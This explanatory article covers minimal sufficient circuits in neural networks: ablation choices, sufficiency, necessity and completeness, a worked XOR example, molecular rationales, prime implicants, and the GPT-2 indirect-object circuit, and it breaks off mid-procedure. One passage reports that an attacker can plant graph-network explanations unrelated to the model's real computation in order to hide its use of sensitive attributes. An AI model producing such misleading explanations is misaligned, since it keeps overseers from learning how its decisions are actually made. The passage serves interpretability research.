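# Minimal sufficient circuits as explanations of neural network behaviour

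## What a minimal sufficient circuit is

A minimal sufficient circuit is a part of a neural network that still produces some behaviour of the whole when researchers switch off or overwrite everything else, and from which no part can be removed without losing that behaviour. The network itself takes numbers that represent an input, such as an image, a sentence or a molecule, and turns them into a prediction through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights, the numbers that fix this arithmetic, but nobody specifies what each weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out afterwards, and a minimal sufficient circuit is one kind of explanation they can give.

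The search for such parts began in image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in the OpenAI essay *Zoom In*, proposed studying small pieces of a network closely instead of looking for one simple account of the whole. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and used "circuit" to mean a subgraph made of a few features (patterns the network detects, such as a curve or a floppy ear) and the weights between them. Many of their circuits had fewer than a dozen features. This small size made claims easier to test, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when a weight in it changes, and can then change the weight and check. If a circuit is small enough, a claim about its behaviour becomes a mathematical statement. A sufficient circuit can also run by itself, so researchers can feed it inputs and compare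 its answers with the network's. But as Olah and colleagues admitted, a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the network, and researchers can still only hope that the smaller statements will eventually add up to an account of the whole.

### Graph, circuit, behaviour

To specify a part of a network, we first need to represent the network as a computational graph, in which nodes are pieces of the calculation and edges carry values from one piece to the next. The same network has many correct graphs. A node may be a single neuron, a filter (a small pattern detector that slides across an image), an attention head (a component of a language model that moves information from one word's position to another's), or a learned feature spread over many neurons. The analyst chooses what counts as a node, so a circuit of twenty neurons is not meaningfully the same size as a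 circuit of twenty attention heads.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) also require a circuit to contain at least one path from the inputs to the outputs, which rules out a set of disconnected nodes. A subgraph can keep two nodes and drop the edge between them, so some researchers measure a circuit's size in edges.

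The behaviour to explain has two ingredients, a set of inputs and a measure on the outputs. A standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied GPT-2 small, an early language model. Their inputs are unfinished sentences about two people, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, its logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gap between two logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only three next words exist and that the network and a candidate circuit give them these invented probabilities:

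| Next word | Whole network | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| John | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The logit difference between the right name and the wrong one is ln(0.80/0.10) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08 for the network and ln(0.40/0.05) = ln 8 for the circuit, so by this measure the circuit matches the network exactly.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the whole distributions. It is the sum over all words of p × ln(p/q), where p is the network's probability for the word and q is the circuit's. Here the sum is 0.80 × ln 2 + 0.10 × ln 2 + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.55) ≈ 0.55 + 0.07 − 0.17 = 0.45. Identical distributions would give 0. By this measure the circuit looks poor, with some reason, since its most likely next word is "the".

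Neither verdict is a mistake, because only the KL divergence takes into account whether a name should come next at all. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several measures. Where these disagree, they trust the logit difference most, because it ignores components that raise the logits of both names together and because the contributions of separate components roughly add. A known weakness is that the logit difference can rise merely because the wrong name's logit has fallen. It also handles badly the heads that push against the right answer, which researchers have found in several language-model circuits. A circuit that omits those heads can have a larger logit difference than the full network, and so "recover" more than 100 per cent of it. The KL divergence counts that excess as an error, but it also tracks variation that nobody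 wanted to explain.

Researchers rarely require a circuit to match a real network exactly, so a claim of sufficiency also needs a tolerance. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a circuit that recovers 80 per cent of the performance with 1 per cent of the components more impressive than one that recovers 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

### What "switched off" means

We can't just remove a node outside the circuit, because later nodes need its value as input. Ablation is the general term for replacing that value with a different number. Suppose a node's value is 9 on sentences where a name repeats and 7 on sentences where none does, and each kind makes up half of a reference set.

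- Zero ablation sets the node to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over the reference set, 8.
- Resample ablation copies in the value the node had on some other input, so 7 or 9 depending on the draw. Researchers usually draw from a "corrupted" input that resembles the original but calls for a different answer.

Later nodes may depend on the 8 that the node supplies on every input as a fixed offset, and zero ablation removes it along with the information about repetition. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, suspected this was the cause, and used averages instead. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the reference inputs and remove only what varies. A circuit that passes under mean or resample ablation is therefore sufficient given everything the reference inputs have in common, which can include a lot, such as grammar, sentence length,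 and the fact that a name comes next.

The choice of ablation can change which edges belong to the minimal circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this in a tiny transformer (the architecture behind current language models) whose weights a compiler produced from a written program, so the true algorithm was known. At each position in a string, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only to get the position of each character. Positions are numbered the same way in every string, so resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy. The output doesn't change, and the edge is left out of the minimal circuit. Zero ablation removes the information, so the edge has to stay. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation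 circuit as the correct one and faulted three automatic search methods for not fully recovering it, although all three used resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues had the methods ablate edges and scored them against the resample circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

A circuit is sufficient only for a given behaviour, ablation and tolerance. The literature has no agreed default for these choices. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same method. For instance, some ablated nodes and others ablated edges. This matters because changing a node affects everything downstream of it, while changing an edge affects only one receiver.

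### Sufficient, necessary, complete

Much of the literature uses "faithful" to mean what "sufficient" means here. Two other properties are easy to confuse with sufficiency, and an example from Wang and colleagues shows how they differ. A network M contains two separate chains of nodes, C1 and C2. Each chain computes the answer by itself, and an OR node at the end outputs the answer if either chain produces it. Let F be 1 when the network shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not. We always keep the OR node and leave it out of the node count.

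Ablating C2 leaves F at 1, so C1 is sufficient. By the same argument, C2 is sufficient too. If only C1 is ablated, F is still 1 because C2 is intact, so C1 is not necessary in the whole network. In the isolated circuit C1, however, ablating any single node of the chain removes the behaviour. Each of those nodes is therefore necessary in the isolated circuit but not in the whole network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) treats breaking the behaviour in an isolated circuit and breaking it in the whole network as separate problems, and a claim that a node "is necessary" is unclear unless it specifies which of the two it refers to.

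Completeness is what C1 lacks. A complete circuit leaves out nothing the network uses for the behaviour, spare parts included. Wang and colleagues test for it by removing the same set of nodes K from the circuit C and from the network M and comparing what remains. The incompleteness score is

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|,

where ∖ means "without", and it should be small for every K inside C. For C = C1 with nothing removed, the score is |1 − 1| = 0. With K = C1 it is |0 − 1| = 1, because the circuit is now empty while the network still has C2. The two chains together score 0 for every K. The trouble with the test is the word "every", since a circuit of 26 nodes already has 67 million subsets.

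Like other work, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that takes less computation. It removes the entire circuit from the network once and counts the circuit as complete if the behaviour collapses. This handles the OR correctly, but it wrongly passes some incomplete circuits when the mechanism is an AND, where two nodes must both be active. Removing either node causes the collapse, so a "circuit" consisting of that one node passes although it omits half the mechanism and cannot do the task. Chen and colleagues derive that the smallest set that is best by the removal test needs only one input of each AND, and that the smallest set that is best for sufficiency needs only one input of each OR.

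That last result is a problem for minimal sufficient circuits as explanations, because a minimal circuit leaves out any spare path the network has. A better search would not help, since minimality requires leaving the path out. Spare paths also exist outside toy models. For example, GPT-2 small has attention heads that take over a job when the heads that normally do it are knocked out.

The OR also makes it hard to find important components by ablating them one at a time in the whole network. Ablating either C1 or C2 alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the reverse experiment, which runs the network on a corrupted input and restores the original value of one component at a time. Restoring either chain brings the answer back, so this experiment finds both. With an AND, only ablation finds both halves. Researchers often call a component "sufficient"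 if restoring it brings the answer back, but this is a weaker sense of the word. Restoring a single late node can bring the answer back because its value already includes the results of the earlier computation. That node is only one stage of the mechanism, and it could not compute that value if one ablated the nodes that feed into it.

### Six nodes and an XOR

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network small enough that we can answer these questions by hand. The network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Its output is the XOR of its six nodes, which hold the following values:

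| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 ⊕ x2 |
| v6 | x2 ⊕ x2 = 0 |

XOR, written ⊕, gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. A value XORed with itself gives 0, and XORing a value with 0 leaves it unchanged. In the full network, v2 and v3 cancel, v4 and v5 cancel, and v6 is 0, so the output is x2. Removing a node means dropping it from the XOR, which is the same as zero ablation.

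The circuit {v4} agrees with the network on the inputs (0,0) and (0,1), because x1 is 0 in both and v4 therefore equals x2. On (1,0), it outputs 1 where the network outputs 0. The circuit is therefore locally sufficient, meaning that it agrees with the network on a given finite set of inputs, but not globally sufficient, which would require agreement on all possible inputs. This network has only four possible inputs, so all of them can be checked. A network that reads images or text has far too many to check, and nearly every sufficiency claim about such a network is local. Hadad and colleagues define an intermediate condition for images, which requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the network's at every point of a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. Establishing this requires a proof, and they obtain such proofs for small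 image classifiers.

The minimality example uses the strictest standard, exact agreement on all four inputs. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses of "minimal", from weak to strong.

**Quasi-minimal.** The circuit is sufficient, and it contains at least one node whose removal breaks it. Their example is {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}. The pairs cancel and x2 remains, so the set is sufficient. Without v1 the output is always 0, which is wrong whenever x2 is 1. The set is quasi-minimal, as they say. Their appendix adds that it is minimal in no stricter sense, and that is a slip:

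- without v2, or without v3, the output is x1 ⊕ x2;
- without v4, or without v5, the output is x2 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x1.

Every removal breaks the circuit, so it also meets the next definition. The set {v1, v6} is only quasi-minimal, because removing v1 breaks the circuit but removing v6 does not.

A **locally minimal** circuit is sufficient, but removing any single node makes it insufficient. This sense of "locally" is unrelated to local sufficiency. For example, {v1, v2, v3} computes x2 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x1 = x2. Without v1 it gives 0, and without v2 or v3 it gives x1 ⊕ x2, so no single node can be removed. But v2 and v3 can be removed together, because v1 alone computes x2. Testing nodes one at a time can't show that these two are unnecessary.

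A circuit is **subset-minimal** if it is sufficient and no proper subset of it is. For example, {v2, v4} is subset-minimal because it gives x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2 and none of its proper subsets gives x2: {v2} gives x1, {v4} gives x1 ⊕ x2, and the empty set gives 0.

A sufficient circuit is **cardinally minimal** if no sufficient circuit in the network has fewer nodes. The example is {v1}, where v1 equals x2. The empty set is not sufficient, so a sufficient circuit needs at least one node. No other single node equals x2, so {v1} is the only sufficient circuit with one node.

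Of the network's 64 sets of nodes, 16 are sufficient. All 16 are quasi-minimal, which is the weakest label, 8 are locally minimal (the ones without v6), 5 are subset-minimal, and 1 is cardinally minimal.

Local minimality and subset-minimality differ because adding a node to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient. Here {v1} is sufficient but {v1, v2} is not. For the same reason, a node can be necessary in the whole network without belonging to the smallest sufficient circuit. That circuit is {v1}, yet v2 is necessary in the whole network, since without it nothing cancels v3 and the output becomes x1 ⊕ x2. In the OR network, a part could be sufficient without being necessary in the whole, so neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other.

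The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} also explain the same network differently. In the first, the network passes x2 straight through, while in the second it mixes x1 into x2 and then removes x1. Both circuits are subset-minimal and reproduce every output exactly, and the only reason to prefer {v1} is that it has fewer nodes. Trained networks also have rival circuits of this kind.

Authors also use the word "minimal" in different senses. Wang and colleagues call a circuit minimal if, for each of its nodes, there is some set of other circuit nodes whose prior removal makes that node matter. In the OR network, the two chains together pass this test, because every node of C1 matters once C2 is removed, and vice versa. But the pair is not minimal under any of the four definitions above, even the weakest, because the other chain still produces the behaviour if we delete any single node or the whole of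 C1.

Researchers have published many circuits without claiming that they are minimal in any of these senses. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers typically check that their collection of components is sufficient but do not claim that it is the smallest. This is understandable, because Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is intractable in general.

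## Molecular rationales: finding the fragment behind a predicted property

Some years before circuits became a research topic, researchers were looking for small sufficient parts of a model's input rather than of the model itself. They called these parts rationales. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a model to rate beers from written reviews and to select the words behind each rating. If it predicts five stars for a beer's colour, for example, it should also select the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A selection counts as a rationale if it is short and alone leads to nearly the same prediction as the full review.

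The model has two parts that learn together. A generator reads the whole review and selects words, and an encoder predicts the rating from the selected words. Nobody tells the generator which words are right. Training minimises this cost instead:

cost = (prediction from the selected words − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words).

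The researchers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The penalty for selecting three adjacent words in the middle of a review is 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, because the selection switches on once and off once, while the penalty for three scattered words is 3λ₁ + 6λ₂. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, which favours phrases because the penalties become 7λ₁ and 15λ₁.

Annotators had marked which sentences in about 1,000 reviews dealt with each aspect of the beer. Of the words the generator selected for appearance, 96 per cent fell in the right sentences, compared with 81 per cent for a model that weights words by attention. This test is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts. A second task, finding similar questions on a forum for Ubuntu users, gives better evidence that rationales suffice. Lei and colleagues measured how high the truly similar questions ranked. Rationales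 with about 12 per cent of the text scored 54.6, slightly above the full question bodies (53.0) but below the titles that users had written (60.0).

### A fragment that passes by itself

Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020), in *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures*, carried the idea over to chemistry. They treat a molecule as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A property predictor r gives each graph a score between 0 and 1, for instance for how likely the molecule is to block a certain enzyme, and the molecule is positive if its score reaches a threshold δ. A rationale for a positive molecule is a subgraph S that meets three conditions:

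- its own score passes, so r(S) ≥ δ;
- it has at most 20 atoms;
- it is connected.

We compute r(S) by feeding the fragment to the predictor as if it were a complete molecule. The definition requires the fragment to be small, but not minimal in any of the four senses that Hadad and colleagues distinguish. For example, a 20-atom fragment qualifies even if five of its atoms would qualify on their own.

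Jin and colleagues wanted to use rationales as building blocks for new drugs. Their main example was designing molecules that block two enzymes, GSK3β and JNK3, because blocking both might help against Alzheimer's disease. They extracted rationales for each enzyme, merged pairs by overlaying their largest shared piece, and trained a second model to expand the merged fragments into whole molecules. When they also required the molecules to be drug-like and easy to make, 74.8 per cent of their designs met all the criteria, against 47.9 per cent for the best earlier method and 2.1 per cent for a version of their model that built molecules without rationales. The rationales clearly helped the generator, but the same enzyme predictors were used to extract the rationales and score the designs, so these figures don't show that the fragments would work in a test tube.

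### Pruning a molecule

The number of subgraphs grows exponentially with the size of the molecule, so Jin and colleagues could not try them all. Instead, they start with the whole molecule and prune it, deleting one outer bond or ring at each step so that what remains stays connected. A chain can lose an atom at its end but not in its middle. Aromatic rings (flat rings such as benzene, whose bonds share electrons) must be removed whole, because half of one would not be a valid structure.

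To decide which deletions to try, they use Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. Every fragment the search reaches is a state s, and every permitted deletion a leads to a smaller fragment. For each deletion the search keeps four numbers:

- N, how often it has tried the deletion;
- W, the total of the scores it eventually reached that way;
- Q = W/N, the average of those scores;
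- R, the predicted score of the fragment immediately after the deletion.

At each state it picks the deletion with the largest Q + U, where

U(s, a) = c × R(s, a) × √(sum of N over all deletions at s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The constant c sets how much the search explores, and Jin and colleagues used c = 10 for the enzymes. Suppose that a fragment allows two deletions with these invented values:

| | Deletion A | Deletion B |
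|---|---|---|
| N | 3 | 1 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| U | 10 × 0.9 × 2/4 = 4.5 | 10 × 0.6 × 2/2 = 6.0 |
| Q + U | 4.9 | 6.7 |

Deletion A leaves the better fragment immediately, but the search has already tried A three times and the later results were poor, so it picks B. A greedy search, such as one later applied to the edges of language models, would choose A and never reconsider. After picking B, the search keeps deleting until the fragment is small enough, then scores the fragment and adds that score to W for every deletion along the path. Twenty such rounds per molecule were enough for Jin and colleagues. In so short a run, U usually determines the choice because Q can't exceed 1, so the search spreads its attempts across many deletions.

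All the small fragments that pass the threshold become rationales. The search extracted 6,299 rationales from a dataset with 2,665 known GSK3β blockers, so a molecule often has several. *AdaptMol* (2025), a paper on drug discovery with few labelled molecules, reuses both the 20-atom limit and the tree search. According to MIT News, researchers who had tested about 39,000 compounds against the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA also adapted the tree search to find out how their model predicted antibiotic activity.

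### Recovering structural alerts

Nobody knows the true rationales for the two enzymes, so Jin and colleagues tested their method on a problem where they knew the answer. Chemists keep lists of structural alerts, which are substructures they associate with toxicity or other hazards. The team took 125,000 molecules from the chemical database ChEMBL and labelled a molecule toxic if it contained any of 164 types of alert, as about 26,500 did. They trained a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring atoms, on 105,000 of the molecules. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the rest. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random toxic molecule above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

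The tree search then recovered exactly the right alert in 46.0 per cent of cases. Integrated gradients, which scores each atom by adding up how strongly the output responds to it as the input grows from a blank baseline to the real molecule, did so in 39.4 per cent. The two nearly tied on a softer measure of overlap with the alert, at 0.861 and 0.857. Both methods usually find the right region, but the tree search gets its exact boundary right somewhat more often.

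A nearly perfect predictor could yield the wrong fragment more than half the time if it relies on a feature that usually occurs with the alert rather than on the alert itself. Azobenzene, one of the alerts, consists of two benzene rings joined by a pair of nitrogen atoms. If almost every training molecule that contained one ring and the nitrogens also contained the second ring, the predictor could do well without using the second ring. A search that returned the fragment without that ring would then correctly identify what the predictor relies on but miss part of the alert.

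The search could also be at fault. Its twenty-atom limit allows surplus atoms, and it can't isolate an alert that covers only part of an aromatic ring if it must remove rings whole. The predictor may also score fragments unreliably, since its AUROC was measured on whole molecules. We can't tell from the 46 per cent figure how much each of these contributes.

The alerts themselves defined the labels, so a single connected fragment determines each label, which makes the test easier than one on measured toxicity, where the cause is rarely so clear. The test is also narrow, because a predictor of these labels has learned to recognise a list of patterns, and nobody exposed a cell or an animal to the molecules. Jin and colleagues conclude that their rationales are "faithful" to the property. Circuit researchers use that word to mean agreement with the model, and in that sense every rationale is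 faithful from the start, because the search keeps only fragments for which the model predicts the property. Comparing the rationales with the alerts also checks whether the model's sufficient fragment is the one that chemists had in mind.

A newer experiment helps separate the quality of the predictor from that of the explanation. Khasanova and Tetko (2026), in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, began with labels even simpler than the alerts, namely whether a molecule contains a given functional group, such as the oxygen–hydrogen pair in alcohols. Their model reached an AUROC of 1.0. They then applied five methods that score each part of the molecule by importance. They compared the resulting maps by cosine distance, which is 0 for maps with the same pattern and 1 for unrelated ones.

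Integrated gradients and two related methods, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, gave almost identical results, with distances below 0.003. Occlusion, which blanks out one symbol of the molecule's written formula at a time, was about 0.03 away from them. All four ranked the right group highest, which is compatible with the 46 per cent because a method can do this without matching the group's boundary atom for atom. Grad-CAM, which calculates importance from an intermediate layer, was more than 0.3 away and spread importance over neighbouring atoms.

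Khasanova and Tetko next trained the model on laboratory results showing whether about 7,000 compounds caused mutations in bacteria. The AUROC was 0.85 and the pattern of agreement was similar. When they randomly flipped a growing share of the training labels, performance fell and the maps agreed less, with a sharp drop in agreement near an AUROC of 0.65. The decline was more gradual for another property. They argue that weak models cause most of the disagreement that earlier work had blamed on the methods, and note that a 2024 study with low agreement used models that scored only between 0.64 and 0.72.

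The argument holds for occlusion and Grad-CAM, whose maps diverged as the model got worse. But integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT stayed close to one another at every noise level, even when half the labels were flipped and the training data contained almost nothing to learn. Agreement among these three is therefore better evidence of their shared mathematics than of their having found the right atoms.

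### What to put in place of the missing atoms

Scoring a fragment alone raises the same worry as ablation in networks. The predictor learned from complete molecules, and a fragment cut from its surroundings may resemble none of them. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, presented by Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, examines a common alternative to cutting, in which the unwanted atoms stay in the graph but all their features are set to zero. This method has a second fault, because the zeroed atoms and their bonds still reveal the shape of the part they are meant to hide.

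Their remedy, counterfactual masking, replaces the unwanted part with other fragments that could plausibly be there and averages the predictions. One version, CReM, takes replacements from a database of fragments that chemists have already seen in the same surroundings, and another, DiffLinker, generates new ones in three dimensions. Circuit researchers would call this a move from zero ablation to resample ablation.

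To test it, Janisiów and colleagues looked for pairs of molecules that share a fragment but differ widely in predicted solubility. If we hide everything except the shared fragment, the two predictions should match. Without masking, they differed by 2.91 on average. Zeroing reduced this to 1.80, CReM to 1.72 and DiffLinker to 1.55. CReM's advantage over zeroing was larger when the hidden part had only one point of attachment (1.68 versus 2.08).

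These gains are modest, since more than half of the original difference remained in every setting. In the full set, both versions also produced valid molecules for only 65 per cent of pairs, so their averages cover fewer and perhaps easier cases than the average for zeroing. Still, counterfactual masking is a better test, because it checks whether a fragment keeps the prediction up when the rest of the molecule is realistic, rather than whether the fragment passes as a tiny molecule of its own. Jin and colleagues do something similar in the second stage of their method, which is more likely to pick rationales that more often grow into passing molecules. However, they had trained the model that completes the molecules to make them pass.

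### Sufficient reasons and trivial explanations

A stricter test comes from logic. A sufficient reason, or prime implicant, is a smallest set of facts about an input that guarantees the prediction whatever else is true. Take a classifier that outputs 1 if x and y both hold, or if z does not. Its two prime implicants are "x and y" and "not z", since either settles the answer regardless of the remaining variables. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, apply this to graphs. For them a subgraph R of a graph G is a prime implicant if

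1. every subgraph between R and G, including R and G themselves, gets the same label as G;
2. no smaller part of R has this property.

A rationale only has to pass alone, but a prime implicant must also pass whichever other parts of the molecule we put back. For example, in the six-node XOR network described earlier, the circuit {v1} reproduces the network, but restoring v2 changes the output, so {v1} is not a prime implicant. The only prime implicant is {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, which has five times as many nodes.

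Azzolin and colleagues contrast prime implicants with what they call trivial explanations. A trivial explanation is the smallest subgraph that, given to the classifier alone, gets the same label as the whole graph. It corresponds to a cardinally minimal circuit. Suppose one classifier outputs 1 if a graph has an edge, and another outputs 1 if no node is isolated. For a triangle of three connected nodes, a single edge with its two end nodes is a trivial explanation for both classifiers. The two have the same trivial explanations on every graph where they agree, so we can't use these explanations to tell them apart. We can use prime implicants, because the second classifier's prime implicants for the triangle need two edges, which together reach all three nodes. With only one edge, putting back the third node without its edges would flip the label.

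This matters in practice because many self-explaining graph networks are trained in ways that favor trivial explanations. Such a network is built like the beer model, with an extractor that picks a subgraph and a classifier that predicts from it. Azzolin and colleagues proved that, if the network predicts perfectly and the extractor makes all-or-nothing choices, several popular training objectives reach their minimum exactly when the network returns trivial explanations.

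This does no harm when the label depends only on whether the graph contains some pattern, as in the structural-alert test. Adding atoms can't remove a pattern that is already there, so any trivial explanation of a positive case is also a prime implicant. However, this is guaranteed only if the classifier itself follows the rule, and a trained network with an AUROC of 0.99 may depart from it on exactly the unusual fragments that a search produces.

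Even in these tasks, a sufficient fragment need not be necessary. A molecule with two alerts is still toxic by definition if we remove one, like the network in which either of two chains could produce the answer. Azzolin and colleagues show that a trivial explanation can therefore score zero on a common measure of faithfulness that requires both sufficiency and necessity. Some recent work uses "rationale" in a sense closer to necessity. In *Multi-Granular Rationale-Guided Molecular LLM for Property Prediction*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2026) rank substructures by how much masking each one in the whole molecule changes the prediction, and pass the top five to a language model as evidence. If a molecule has two alerts, masking either might change the prediction little, so both could fall outside the top five although each is sufficient.

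Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, found a worse failure in self-explaining networks. The extracted subgraph can be unrelated to how the network arrives at its label, even when the network predicts as well as possible. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of sensitive attributes, but they can also arise in ordinary training, and most existing measures of faithfulness can miss them. One possible cause is that the extractor sees the whole input, so it could work out the answer itself and pass it to the classifier through an otherwise meaningless choice of subgraph. The subgraph would then not explain the label, even though the classifier's prediction depended on it alone.

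### Sufficient reasons for chemical reactions

Prime implicants avoid some of these problems, but they are hard to compute and place strong requirements on the classifier. In *Prime Implicant Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction*, Weinbauer, Phan and colleagues (2025) applied them to a model that predicts whether a chemical reaction can happen. They represent a reaction as a single graph in which each edge records a bond before and after the reaction. The bonds that change form the reaction centre. An explanation must be connected and contain the reaction centre, and every larger connected piece of the reaction that contains the explanation must also count as feasible.

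The algorithm starts from the full reaction and removes one edge at a time to get smaller pieces. Whenever the model classifies a piece as infeasible, the algorithm discards it and everything smaller inside it. The smallest pieces left are the explanations. Because the number of pieces grows exponentially, Weinbauer and colleagues used only reactions with at most 25 non-hydrogen atoms, all of one type, in which nitrogen replaces oxygen on a carbon atom. The model's predictions were correct about 86 per cent of the time.

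For 179 reactions they worked out by hand which atoms and bonds a chemist would name, and rated the explanations against these. Only 3 per cent were perfect or good, meaning they contained the expected part and at most three extra carbon atoms. Seventy per cent were rated bad or no explanation at all. Most contained the expected part but included too much around it.

A single wrong prediction can cause this. Suppose a thousand intermediate pieces lie between the right fragment and the full reaction, and the model misclassifies each with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others. The right fragment survives only if the model gets them all right, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Weinbauer and colleagues reduced the problem by lowering the predicted probability at which a reaction counts as feasible from 0.5 to 0.2. Good ratings then rose to 16 per cent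 and bad ones fell to 54 per cent. At 0.1, many explanations shrank to the bare reaction centre, which is too small to explain anything. Even at the best setting, a typical reaction had 33 explanations, and one had 823. Some of the rejected pieces may also be truly infeasible reactions, in which case the fault lies in how the pieces were generated.

### Atoms and neurons

The search for a rationale and the search for a circuit match almost term by term:

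| Searching a molecule | Searching a network |
|---|---|
| Atoms | Neurons, or whatever else serves as a node |
| Bonds | Edges |
| Property score | Behaviour measure, such as the logit difference |
| Threshold the fragment must pass | Tolerance within which the circuit must match the network |
| Masking or cutting away atoms | Ablation |
| Structural alerts | Known circuits, such as those a compiler has written into a network |

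Some rows match better than others. A rationale only has to score above a threshold, so a fragment that scores 0.51 can count as a rationale for a molecule that scores 0.99, whereas a circuit whose output was that far from its network's would usually count as a failure. Known circuits are also much scarcer than structural alerts. Jin and colleagues could label 125,000 molecules from a list of alerts, but the true circuit is known for few networks other than small ones built for the purpose. Unlike a rationale, which explains a single molecule, a circuit also has to work for a whole set of inputs.

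Rationales differ from circuits mainly in being part of the input rather than part of the model. The tree search needs only the predictor's scores, and for the two enzymes the predictors were random forests, which are collections of decision trees, rather than neural networks. Two models that give every graph the same score have the same rationales, even if they compute the score differently. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) similarly criticizes text rationales and related methods for shedding little light on a network's internal computations. If azobenzene is enough for a prediction of toxicity, we still don't know which neurons detect it or whether they check for both rings. To find out, we have to remove parts of the model while leaving the input whole. We also need a measure to replace the property score, which is straightforward when the model only has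 to choose between two names but much less so when the property is something like deception.

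## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, found by hand and retested

Wang and colleagues used the logit difference to search GPT-2 small for the part that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the last clause and John is its subject. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls this the most replicated task in the field, so the original claims have been retested many times.

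Wang and colleagues generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average gap was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. A simple procedure that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other would be enough to do this. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure.

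### From "John" to "Mary"

GPT-2 small keeps a list of numbers for each word, and every layer adds something to these lists. Only the attention heads move information from one word's list to another's, while other layers, called MLPs, process each word separately. There are 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. At each word, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from that word and from every earlier one. The better a key matches, the more attention its word gets. The head then copies information, called a value, from each word, weights the values by attention, and adds their sum to the current word's list.

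The 26 heads fall into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back at the first and record where it was |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", find "went" through the record left there, and add to the same signal |
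| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", read the signal from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", look at "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Look at the same name but lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy names too, but matter mainly when the name movers are missing |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for subject. These heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the place where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the name, the position or both pointed the wrong way. The resulting logit difference was close to

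2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each variable is 1 if the signal is the original one and −1 if it is inverted, and the name variable is 0 if the name is unrelated. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now chose "John" about as firmly as it had chosen "Mary". The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal. The heads therefore mostly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence.

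### Tracing the heads with path patching

Wang and colleagues found the groups in reverse order, starting at the output. At each stage they needed to know which heads act directly on a given receiver, such as the logits or the queries of the name movers. Ordinary ablation can't show this. If a head adds 2 to the receiver directly and another 1 by way of a second head, ablating it changes the receiver by 3. Their method, path patching, isolates the 2. For a sender head h and a receiver r it takes four runs of the model:

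1. Run the original sentence and save what every head outputs.
2. Run a corrupted sentence, with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John, and save the outputs again.
3. Run the original sentence with h set to its corrupted output and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Save what r would compute from this.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replace only r with the saved value, let everything after r respond, and measure the logit difference.

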